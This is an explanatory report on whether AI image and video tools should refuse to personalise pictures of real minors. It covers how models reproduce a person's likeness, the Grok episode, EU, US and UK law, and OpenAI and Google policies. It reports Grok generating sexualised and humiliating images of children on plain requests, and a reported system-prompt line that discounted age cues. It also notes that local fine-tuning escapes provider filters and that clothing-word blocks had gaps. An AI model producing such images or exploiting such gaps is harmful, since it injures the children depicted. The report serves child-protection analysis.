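# Refusing to personalise AI images and videos to real minors

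## How a model comes to depict a particular child, and the harm that follows

Personalisation, or identity-conditioned generation, means making images or video of a particular person using photos of them, a stored likeness, their name or a model trained on them. Companies sell it as an ordinary feature. A user uploads a portrait and gets the same face on a ski slope or in the style of an old oil painting. The feature works just as well on a portrait of a child, and the person who uploads it doesn't have to be the child, a parent or anyone the child has met. A provider can refuse such requests, but it usually relies on software that judges from a photo whether someone is under 18, and that software mistakes some children for adults and some adults for children.

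### How a model draws a particular person

Most image models work by removing noise, or random speckle. In training, developers add noise to a very large number of captioned pictures and adjust the network until it predicts well which part of each result is noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise in many small steps, each guided by the words of the prompt. Other models build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Video models extend these methods over many frames and have to keep a face the same from one frame to the next. Training sets the model's weights, a long list of numbers that capture how faces, bodies, clothes and rooms tend to look. Models normally generate pictures from these weights rather than by looking up stored photographs.

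When a user asks such a model for a boy on a beach, it usually generates a boy who does not exist. To depict a particular boy, the model needs information about his appearance, which can come from four sources.

The simplest method is a reference image, a photo the user supplies with the request so that the output keeps the person's appearance. Photo editing is a form of this in which the model keeps most of the original picture and changes the part the user names. The provider receives the photo and can inspect it before generating anything.

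Some apps store a person's likeness instead. The person records their face once, often with their voice, and can then appear in new videos without another upload. Friends with permission can sometimes request these videos too. Enrolment is an obvious time for the provider to check age and consent, but a mistake at that stage carries over into every later video.

A model can depict someone from their name alone if its training data included many captioned photos of them. This is true of film stars, heads of state and some child actors, but not of a pupil at the local school. A request that relies on a name includes no photo, so the provider can examine only the prompt and the finished picture.

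Fine-tuning stores a person's likeness in a model's weights. Someone trains an existing model further on a small set of photos of that person, and the altered model then depicts them on request. If the model is hosted on the provider's servers, the provider can inspect the photos. But anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on their own computer, where the provider's filters don't apply.

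For ordinary children, the photo matters much more than the name. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the European research group AI Forensics, analysed 20,000 images made by Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. A vision model recognised a public figure in only 6% of them, and Bouchaud concludes that the great majority probably showed regular users or lesser-known influencers. Blocking the names of famous children would have done little to protect the children in that sample.

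### Real children, invented children and harmless photos

An identifiable minor is a real person under 18 whom someone, such as a classmate or an aunt, could recognise in the output, even if nobody knows the child's name. An invented child does not correspond to any real person. Whether a provider should generate invented children at all, for a storybook or an advert for school shoes, is a separate question from personalisation, though sexual images of them are already criminal in many jurisdictions.

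A finished picture often does not show whether the child in it is real or invented, because a photorealistic invented ten-year-old looks like a real one. The difference is where the face came from, so a provider that wants to allow pictures of children in general but refuse pictures of real ones has to check the upload, the stored likeness and the name used to make the picture. Drawing style does not reliably distinguish them either, since a whole class can still recognise a child in a cartoon made from a school photo.

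The uploaded photo can be entirely innocent, in which case a filter that checks uploads will find nothing wrong with it. The model needs only the face and can generate a body, a pose, clothes and a room. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes Grok users working from ordinary photos that people had posted online. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions a child's "before-school selfie" among the pictures that users had Grok alter, and Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports the same of girls' school photos.

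This also defeats hash matching, an older safeguard in which platforms compute digital fingerprints, called hashes, of known abuse images and block any upload that matches. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief, lists hash matching among the measures that X described to regulators. It catches copies of known images, but a newly generated picture has not been hashed yet, and neither has the selfie it was made from.

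### Counting a filter's mistakes

A miss is an image of a minor that the filter treats as an adult or lets through. A false refusal is a permitted request, such as one showing an adult, that the filter blocks. Suppose a service personalises photos of adults but refuses photos of minors. In this invented example, it receives 10,000 photos, of which 200 show minors.

| | Filter refuses | Filter lets through | Total |
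|---|---|---|---|
| Photo shows a minor | 180 | 20 (misses) | 200 |
| Photo shows an adult | 490 (false refusals) | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of images of minors that the filter flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged images that show minors, here 180 of 670, or about 27%. The filter wrongly refuses only 5% of images of adults, but adults outnumber minors by so much that nearly three in four refusals involve an adult.

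If the same filter runs on a service popular with teenagers, where 2,000 of the 10,000 photos show minors, it flags 1,800 of those along with 400 photos of adults. Its precision rises to 82%, although the software has not changed. A precision figure therefore means little without the share of requests that showed minors. Recall stays the same as long as the minors in the two groups are equally easy to recognise, but it is hard to measure on a live service because nobody has a list of the minors the filter missed. High recall is also easy to achieve on its own, since a filter that refused every photo would score 100%, with a precision of only 2% in the first group.

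### The Grok episode

Grok's developer, xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence), opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit reported by the Associated Press (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). A user could reply to another person's post, mention Grok's account and ask it to change the photo, and the account then published the result publicly. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies came from someone who had not written the original post. AI Forensics stresses that plain requests worked and users did not have to trick the system.

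Use of Grok's image generator rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted the images from Grok's account for the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They found 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million, about fourteen times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

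Grok's output included children from early on. On 28 December it produced a sexualised image of two girls whose ages a later message from its account estimated at 12 to 16. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) points out that the chatbot wrote this message at a user's request, while xAI had been silent for days. The message, which many people took for a company apology, is therefore no evidence of what anyone at xAI knew or intended. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that takes reports of child sexual abuse imagery, gave firmer evidence on 8 January. Its *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that analysts found criminal imagery of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, and that users of a dark web forum were boasting of having made it.

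Most accounts repeat a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results, which scale up to about three million sexualised images and 23,338 sexualised images of children.

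The researchers had an OpenAI model score how likely each image was to show a minor. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) explains that people then reviewed the images the model had flagged as likely showing a child. Red Hot Cyber reports that they kept those in which the subject was clearly a minor, and gives the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as 95%. That score measures how well the model identified photorealistic sexualised images, not how well it judged age.

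The estimate of 23,000 rests on only 101 cases in the sample, so chance alone puts the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Reviewers could also remove adults whom the model had misclassified as children, but nobody rechecked the images it had classified as adults, so a 16-year-old who looked 20 was not counted. In the terms of the table, precision was probably high and recall is unknown, which suggests that the estimate is low for older teenagers.

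The number could also overstate how many children were depicted in child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the legal category of sexual imagery of under-18s, for two reasons. First, the center used a broader definition of sexualised images, which included underwear and swimwear. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 CSAM images, which treats a central estimate as a minimum and the center's broader category as a criminal one. Second, the center counted images, not children. One girl may appear in many of them, some of the faces may be invented, and the researchers did not have the original photos to compare. The total excludes a further 9,900 or so cartoon-style images of children, which the center estimated separately.

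Bouchaud's sample covered 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. Google's Gemini model classified 2% of them, or about 400, as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed these by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women, some of them very young, in minimal attire. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with the center's 0.5%. The lower figure is unsurprising because most of Bouchaud's week came before the surge and the category was narrower. Both figures depend on a model's initial estimate of age.

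I would put more weight on the other 370. Roughly nine in ten of the images that appeared to show minors did not show them in minimal attire, so a filter that looked only for undress would have passed them. A refusal to personalise minors covers these images too. A filter would also have missed many images because of the volume. If 2% of 4.6 million images showed minors, a filter with 90% recall would still have let through about 9,200 of those 92,000 in 11 days.

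### What X changed

On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them after it. About a week after the change, X announced that it no longer let anyone prompt the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

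The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in AI Forensics' first sample to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, so something worked, at least in part. The fall came so close to both changes that it is impossible to tell from the figures which of them caused it. The figures also combine adults and minors, so there is no before-and-after count for children.

The restrictions had gaps that were easy to find. Conger and colleagues saw the account refuse most requests for bikinis but still produce images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. AI Forensics analysed two thousand user conversations with Grok, found some synthetic media of people it suspected were minors, and reported them to the French authorities. On X, 29% of the sexualised images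 of children in the center's sample were still online on 15 January, according to Engadget.

X also said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation. But the restrictions it announced depended on whether the user paid and what the person in the picture wore, not on whether that person was a child.

### Where the investigations stand

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and prosecutors and regulators elsewhere opened cases. The two main regulatory investigations in Europe were still open at the start of December.

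Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the duties at issue, which include assessing the risk of illegal content and protecting children. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that Ofcom had concluded by 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case. The investigation therefore covers X, the platform, and not xAI, which built the model. Ofcom also scheduled its own tests of X and Grok for February and March.

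In October, the case moved to the stage where Ofcom decides whether X broke the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that the focus has narrowed to illegal content and the handling of complaints, after X changed its systems to keep pornography from under-18s and unverified users. It also cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users wrote that the subjects had not consented. If Ofcom thinks X failed in its duties, it must issue a provisional decision and hear the company's response before making a final one. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

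The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act on very large platforms, opened a formal investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service. Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in any of X's three annual risk reports. The measures they described for protecting minors were mostly age checks and controls on which minors could access the platform. Neither protects a child whose photo someone else uploads.

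In the United States, California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January, and on 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and related companies under consumer protection law. According to Rankin, Virginia alleges that Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model, included the statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily imply someone underage. If that is right, the company told its model to resolve doubt about age in favour of the request, and so accepted that it would miss more minors. The company replied that sexual content involving minors is abhorrent, that it tightened protections promptly once "bad actors" had found ways to misuse the tool, and that it notifies law enforcement. Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, reports a survivor's allegation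 that Grok used photos of her to generate new illegal images. Musk has denied knowing of any naked underage images from Grok.

### Harms beyond sexual imagery

Most of the cases with teenagers that Bouchaud describes began harmlessly, with a girl posting a picture of herself and asking Grok for a playful change, such as turning her into a ballerina. Other users, apparently men, then replied with their own requests. Under one such post, some asked for her in swimwear or in explicitly sexual scenes, one asked for her in an SS uniform, and another asked for her to be obese and have Down syndrome. Grok produced all of these pictures. A nudity filter would not catch the last two, but they would very likely upset a teenager.

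Bullying of this kind needs no skill, and on X other users could see it. Impersonation needs little more skill, and a video in which a pupil seems to insult a teacher or confess to a theft can cause harm before anyone asks whether it is real. Extortion also becomes easier, because a blackmailer who once had to obtain an intimate picture or talk the child into sending one can now make one from a selfie and threaten to send it to the family. The threat works even if the child knows the picture is fake, because the child cannot be sure that others will know.

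The child also loses control over their own likeness, even when no single picture is very bad. They did not choose the scene, may never learn who asked for it, and cannot take back the copies. AI Forensics argues that the law's focus on "sexually explicit" material misses this kind of harm, and gives the example of a generated image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

It is harder to measure how common these harms are than to show that they exist. AI Forensics cites a UNESCO figure that 58% of women worldwide have experienced gender-based violence through technology, and another source's claim that deepfake content has grown by 550% since 2019, with 99% of it aimed at women and girls. The first figure covers far more than generated images, the second counts content rather than victims, and neither separates children from adults. The Grok samples are more useful here because they do separate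 them. About 2% of one week's images appeared to show someone aged 18 or younger, and about 0.5% of the images from an overlapping 11 days were sexualised images of children. But researchers could take those samples only because Grok's account posted its output in public. Samples of that kind don't include pictures shared in a class group chat or sent privately to a child with a demand for money.

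## What laws and providers require now

As of December 2026, the main laws on AI imagery in the European Union, the United States and Britain forbid sexual pictures of children but do not restrict most other pictures of them. If a stranger turns a nine-year-old's school photo into a cheerful cartoon, these laws rarely give the family a remedy. A provider can still refuse the request under its own rules. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, refused photos of children in its video tool in 2024 and in its image editor in 2025, but that rule appears in neither its current usage policies nor its latest description of its image safeguards.

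### The European Union's ban

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits a short list of practices outright. Lawmakers added two practices to the list in 2026, and these bans took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording of the ban. One rule covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or alter CSAM. A company that breaks either rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

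The CSAM item applies regardless of consent. A parent cannot authorise such a picture, and a 17-year-old cannot authorise one of themselves. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that tracks media law, notes an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which protects police investigators, for example. The item also covers realistic images of invented children, because it takes its definition from a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse that includes them.

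Neither item applies to a picture of a child on a ski slope, or to some pictures that many parents would call sexual. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban. Its recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain the law's purpose and guide courts in reading it, exclude "partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed" from the item on intimate images, provided they show no sexually explicit activity. A generated picture of a 14-year-old in a bikini would therefore usually fall outside that item. It would count as CSAM under the directive only if it showed sexually explicit conduct or, for mainly sexual purposes, her sexual organs. An unknown share of the sexualised images of children in the Grok estimate would fall outside the ban for the same reason.

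The recitals also explain why lawmakers made the ban so narrow. Banning an AI system restricts freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, and the European Union defends this ban as "closely tailored" to serious harm. That defence would be much harder to make for a ban on all generated pictures of real children, which would also stop a father from putting his daughter's face on a birthday card.

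### What the ban demands of a general image tool

An app built to undress people is illegal under the ban whatever safeguards it has. Most image models have other purposes. Under the recitals, their providers break the law if the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using the system and they lack reasonable and adequate safeguards against it. After Grok, few providers of photo editors could argue that they did not foresee this misuse.

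The European Union's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting uses and acting on reports. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, also mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection. To count as adequate, the measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them that need no significant technical change to the system. When someone reports that a safeguard has failed, the provider must correct it, as far as is reasonable given how it released the model.

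The examples do not include refusing to personalise minors, although that would fit under restrictions on use. A provider can comply with both items without such a refusal, and without estimating anyone's age, if it reliably blocks every sexual or nude picture. Age matters for compliance when a service lets consenting adults make nude pictures of themselves, because the provider must then keep children out of a feature that is lawful for adults. Refusing children's photos is also not enough on its own, because a user can ask for CSAM in words without uploading anything.

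The law's reference to the state of the art connects it to the companies' voluntary rules. If most large providers turned away photos of children, a regulator could reasonably ask why a competitor did not. The regulator's case is weaker if the large providers accept such photos and rely on checking the result. It is still unclear how far regulators will take this argument. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027.

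The ban treats users more leniently than providers. It covers a user only if they are a "deployer", the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system other than for personal, non-professional purposes, and they intend to make the forbidden material. A teenager who makes a nude picture of a classmate at home therefore falls under national criminal law instead.

Enforcement has barely started. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites after the ban took effect. These sites did not withdraw on their own, but the article appeared on 3 December, one day into the ban, which is too early to show much about how regulators will act.

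Another duty in the AI Act does cover harmless pictures. Providers must mark generated output as AI-made in a form that software can read, and Jarovsky notes that the grace period for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 also ended on 2 December. The mark may help a school show that a video of a pupil is fake, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making the video.

### The United States

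The Take It Down Act, a federal law signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning computer-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. When the image shows a minor, prosecutors must prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire, but they do not have to prove a lack of consent. The maximum sentence is then three years in prison, compared with two when the victim is an adult.

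Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The duty applies mainly to services that exist to host what users post, such as social networks, and probably doesn't cover a website that only generates pictures for download. It begins only after the image has been published and somebody has recognised the child.

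The Act's definition of an intimate image centres on exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit conduct. A parent therefore cannot use the 48-hour procedure against a fake video of their son confessing to a theft, even if the video is seriously harming him.

Older federal law covers the making of the image. Section 2256 of Title 18 of the US Code includes in child pornography any picture created or altered so that an "identifiable minor" appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The prosecution must show that viewers could recognise an actual person by the face or another distinguishing feature, but it need not prove who the person is. The definition also covers adults whose childhood photos were used, so a 30-year-old whose school portrait was used to make such a picture counts as an identifiable minor. A filter that checked only the person's present age would classify them as an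 adult.

State laws vary more. California's Assembly Bill 1831, in force since January 2025, extended the state's CSAM offences to AI-generated and digitally altered images. Like the federal statutes, it covers only sexual material. Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect in July 2024. Its supporters wanted to protect musicians from cloned voices, but it gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness, and a picture does not have to be sexual to infringe that right.

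The ELVIS Act also allows lawsuits against people who supply software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness without authorisation. For a minor, a parent or guardian must give that authorisation. A model fine-tuned on photos of one Tennessee schoolgirl might well count as such software, but a general photo editor probably would not, because it has many other uses. The Act therefore gives families a possible claim over harmless pictures without requiring providers of ordinary image tools to refuse children's photos.

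State attorneys general can also use laws that do not mention images. The Virginia and Oregon suits over Grok are based on consumer protection law, which lets attorneys general argue that a company misled the public about its product's safety. A provider that publishes a rule on photos of children but does not enforce it could face the same kind of claim.

### Britain

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child. Parliament extended it in 1994 to "pseudo-photographs", which are computer-made images that appear to be photographs. If the main impression is that the person shown is a child, the image counts as showing a child, whatever the real age of anyone whose photo was used to make it. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offence to possess certain obscene images of children that don't look like photographs,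 including drawings.

In England, a jury decides whether a picture is "indecent" by ordinary standards of propriety, not by a list of body parts. A sexually posed picture of a girl in swimwear could therefore qualify, even though the same picture might fall outside the EU's ban. A provider that serves both markets cannot rely on a filter that detects only nudity. It has to recognise when the person in a revealing picture may be a child, so here the legal minimum starts to depend on apparent age.

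The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating an intimate deepfake, or asking someone to create one, without the subject's consent. These apply only to deepfakes of adults, because the 1978 Act already covered those of children. None of these offences applies to an AI picture of a pupil on a ski slope or one that appears to show a pupil insulting a teacher. Harassment or defamation law may help in the second case, but both deal with what a person did with the picture, and neither requires the provider to refuse to make it. Data protection law can also apply to harmless uploads, because a child's photo is personal data.

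### Policies and blocks

A provider's own rules are either usage policies or blocks. Users agree to follow a usage policy, and the provider can close the accounts of those who break it. A block is software that stops a request or withholds the result, whether or not the user has read any policy. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) sets a strict policy that users may not edit pictures of "any real individual without their explicit consent". This covers every child in every photo, but it depends on the user's honesty and does not explain who may consent for a six-year-old.

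OpenAI opened Sora, its first public video generator, only to adults, and it bars children under 13 from all its products. Like X's age checks, these rules limit who may use a tool and do not cover the child in an uploaded photo.

### From refusal to restriction at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, reports that when Sora launched in December 2024, it rejected any request to turn an image into a video if the image showed someone under 18. OpenAI's published user guidelines also prohibited "depicting real minors". In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI made the same commitment for uploaded images but tied it to a test period for the feature.

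The rule still allowed fictional children. Users could describe a child in words, though Sora then applied stricter limits on sexual, violent and self-harm content. It also accepted cartoons, sketches and animated figures of children as long as they were not sexual. In practice the software was stricter than the policy, since in OpenAI's own test it labelled about three in ten of these drawings as real children.

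In March 2025, OpenAI added a similar block to ChatGPT's new image generator, which ran on the GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) states that "editing uploaded images of photorealistic children will not be allowed". A classifier labelled each upload as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. It was designed to label a photo of a mother and her baby as "child", and OpenAI tuned it to treat doubtful cases the same way.

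The block depended on the photo rather than the finished picture, so it applied to a request to turn a photo of a real boy into a watercolour but not to a request for a photorealistic picture of an invented boy. OpenAI also tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, which covered famous children the model could draw from their names alone.

OpenAI was loosening other rules at the time, including its earlier bar on depicting adult public figures. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang, who worked on model behaviour at the company, wrote that where a decision involved younger people, "we decided to play it safe". According to the addendum, the block applied "at launch", and OpenAI would consider whether it could safely allow such edits later.

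Sora 2, released in September 2025, had a broader restriction. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the company restricted all video uploads and uploads of images featuring any photorealistic person, adult or child. Real people could appear only if they had enrolled through a feature called cameo, which stored their likeness and let them decide who could use it. *Sora 2 API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes stricter conditions for programmers from October 2025, under which the service rejected any input image with a human face.

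Blocking every face, rather than only children's faces, avoids the need to estimate anyone's age. A photo of a 17-year-old who looks 25 is refused like any other. However, adults cannot animate a photo of themselves without enrolling first, and a company that wants people to make videos with their friends will feel pressure to drop the block.

Cameo also ended the complete exclusion of real minors from Sora. Teenagers could use the new app, and OpenAI said it would limit how others could use a teenager's likeness and apply tighter filters when its software detected a possible minor in an upload or a cameo. A 15-year-old could therefore appear in a generated video if they agreed to it. This is easier to defend than accepting a stranger's upload of the teenager's picture, because the teenager has at least taken part. But a 15-year-old may not be able to judge what classmates will do with the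 feature.

### The consent box

In March 2026 OpenAI went further and let Sora users make videos from photos of other people. OpenAI said this was so people could use pictures of "family and friends" (*Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). Before uploading a photo, users had to attest that they had the right to use it and that the people in it had consented. Sora no longer refused a photo because it showed a real child, but OpenAI moderated photos with "kids and young-looking persons" more strictly and put tighter limits on what Sora would make from them. Every resulting video carried a watermark when shared.

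The change had an obvious benefit for parents, because they took most of the photos of children on their phones and a rule that refuses all such photos will mostly disappoint them. But a provider can't use an attestation to tell a parent from anyone else, since someone who means to humiliate a child will tick the box, and so will a thoughtless classmate. Most requests to Grok on X came from people who had not written the original post, so a service cannot assume that the person who has a photo is entitled to use it. The attestation mainly gives the company grounds to act against the user afterwards.

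People who had enrolled their likeness in Sora could see every video that used it, including other users' unpublished drafts, and delete any of them. OpenAI described no such control for people who appeared in an uploaded photo. Apart from the stricter filters, a child in an uploaded photo had less protection than an adult who had enrolled, and would have had to come across the video before reporting it.

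People outside OpenAI had little time to study the new rule. OpenAI closed the Sora product on 26 April 2026, about five weeks after announcing it. OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora* records that the underlying models and the service for programmers shut down on 24 September, with no direct replacement.

### The present rule for ChatGPT

OpenAI released its current image tool, ChatGPT Images 2.5, on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found it much better than its predecessor at keeping people and pets looking like themselves. A clear rule on children now matters more than it did in 2025, because classmates can more easily recognise a closer likeness.

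OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* sets out no rule for photos of children. It describes checks on the prompt, the uploaded image, the two together and the finished picture. It also mentions extra evaluations for "higher-risk categories around minors", but doesn't give their results. The published test scores cover nine areas, such as sexual content, hate and violence, and none is specific to minors. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) described similar checks and also left out the 2025 prohibition.

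OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, are more specific about harm. They prohibit sexualising anyone under 18, harassment, and shaming minors for their bodies or appearance. They also prohibit using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". These rules would forbid the sexual pictures that Grok users made from the teenager's selfie, and the one that made her obese. A realistic picture of her as a ballerina would also break them if she had not agreed to it and viewers might take it for a photograph, but an obvious cartoon probably would not.

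On the published evidence, ChatGPT has no general ban on harmless edits of children's photos, and its checks appear to focus on what the user wants to do with the photo. It may still refuse some of these photos, because OpenAI has not announced that it withdrew the 2025 block. An Axios writer mentions making soccer cards for a son's team, which hints that such uses are ordinary, though a soccer card does not need a photo of the player. Neither a parent nor a competitor studying current practice can tell from the documents whether ChatGPT still refuses some of these photos.

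The two approaches differ most on non-sexual pictures of real minors. A rule based on who is in the photo refuses all of them. A rule based on the request has to anticipate each kind of cruelty, and a filter can miss an insult that only the child's classmates would understand. The request-based rule is more useful, though, because it lets a grandmother make a birthday card.

### Google's permission list

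Google offers its video model, Veo, to businesses and programmers through a cloud service called Vertex AI. Google Cloud's documentation, as of February 2026, lists a safety category called "Child", under which Veo rejects requests to depict children unless two conditions hold. The programmer must have set the personGeneration option, which controls which people may appear, to "allow_all", and Google must have put the customer's project on an allowlist of projects permitted to use the feature.

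This default is stricter than OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 rules in one respect. The category covers "content depicting children" with no exception for fictional children or cartoons, so a toy company without permission cannot generate a fictional child for an advert. A similar category with its own allowlist covers photorealistic pictures of prominent people.

Once Google has approved a project, the "Child" category no longer blocks requests, and the documentation does not distinguish between an invented child and a real one in a reference image. The documentation still lists Veo's other filters as separate categories, including those for sexual content and for prohibited content related to child safety. But the customer largely decides whether its users may animate a photo of someone else's child. A picture-book publisher and an app that animates family photos might both have good reasons to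 ask for access, but only the app would handle thousands of real children's faces.

Unlike an anonymous tick box, an allowlist lets the provider find out who the customer is and withdraw access later. It suits a company that sells to businesses, but would be hard to copy in a consumer app with hundreds of millions of users, where the provider would have to check each parent.

The table compares OpenAI's and Google's rules on children and real people's photos, with each row describing the published position at the date shown.

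| Product and date | Uploads showing minors | Stylised output | Video | Consent required | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, December 2024 | Refused | Non-sexual drawings of children allowed | Yes | Consent did not lift the refusal | Invented children described in text, under stricter limits |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o, March 2025 | Refused if photorealistic | Refused if made from a real child's photo | No | Consent did not lift the refusal | Invented children, including photorealistic ones |
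| Sora 2, September 2025 | Restricted, as for any photorealistic person | No separate rule | Yes | The person's own enrolment | Teenagers' own stored likeness, under tighter limits |
| Sora, March 2026 | Allowed under stricter limits | No separate rule | Yes | User's attestation that the people shown agreed | Enrolled users could control their stored likeness |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, November 2026 | No published refusal | No separate rule | No | Yes, if the likeness could pass as authentic | OpenAI may exempt approved partners from some rules |
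| Google Veo on Vertex AI, February 2026 | Refused by default | Refused by default | Yes | None stated | Approved projects that also turn the option on |

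## Writing the rule: whom it protects and what it forbids

A provider that refuses to personalise AI images and videos to real minors must define "real", "minor" and "personalise". Engineers need definitions that software can check in a picture, and support staff need definitions they can use to settle complaints. A usable rule might read: "We do not make or alter pictures or video to show a real, recognisable person who is under 18, or who was under 18 in the photo supplied." Each term has some borderline cases.

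### Defining the terms

**Real** means that the person exists or once existed. The neighbours' son is a clear case. An AI-generated child is a borderline one, because the child does not exist but the software receives only a lifelike picture. A customer of Google's video model Veo complained in *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 (Vertex AI)*, a post on Google's developer forum, that a filter for realistic likenesses had blocked avatars of people who do not exist.

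A provider can recognise some invented faces by checking for its own watermark. OpenAI embeds an invisible one in pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5. But a watermark shows only that a model made the picture, which may be based on a photo of a real child. To rely on the watermark, the provider would also have to record whether the original request included a photo of a person.

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, a person can be **identifiable** by their face or by another feature, such as a unique birthmark. A portrait is a clear case. A girl photographed from behind in a football shirt with her name on it is borderline, because her teammates would know her but a face detector would find nothing. In ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools*, the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz complains that requiring an identifiable victim raises the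 threshold for protection. A provider doesn't have to prove its case in court, so it can treat every visible face as identifiable and have staff judge photos like the footballer's.

The definition of **under 18** has to account for a person's age in the photo and their age now. A nine-year-old in this year's school photo is clearly covered, but a childhood photo of a woman who is now fifty is a borderline case. A provider should protect her from sexual imagery made from that photo, as US law does, whatever it decides about harmless edits. Software usually can't tell when a photo was taken, so it can judge only apparent age. It will also block edits to photos of some adults who look young, especially if the provider sets the age threshold above 18 as a margin.

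**Photorealistic** is ambiguous because it can describe the upload or the result. In its ban on intimate imagery, the European Union counts a depiction as realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body "in a credible real-life manner", however fanciful the setting. By that test, a fake phone video of a boy insulting his teacher is clearly realistic. A comic-book superhero with the boy's face is borderline, because the ban doesn't cover cartoonish bodies but the face may still be a good likeness.

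Photorealism in an upload suggests that the child is real. Viewers may also believe that a photorealistic result shows a real event, which is a good reason to treat such results more strictly. That does not justify exempting cartoons altogether, because a cartoon can humiliate a child whom classmates recognise. The sample rule therefore does not mention photorealism.

**Personalised** keeps its earlier meaning and covers every source of a likeness, not only uploads. Moving a boy from his school photo to a ski slope clearly counts, while removing a litter bin from behind him is borderline. The European Union does not treat changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate image as manipulation if the change exposes nothing more. A provider could likewise exempt brightness changes and small repairs, but exempting all background changes would let a user place the boy outside a prison.

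### Refusing every photo of a minor

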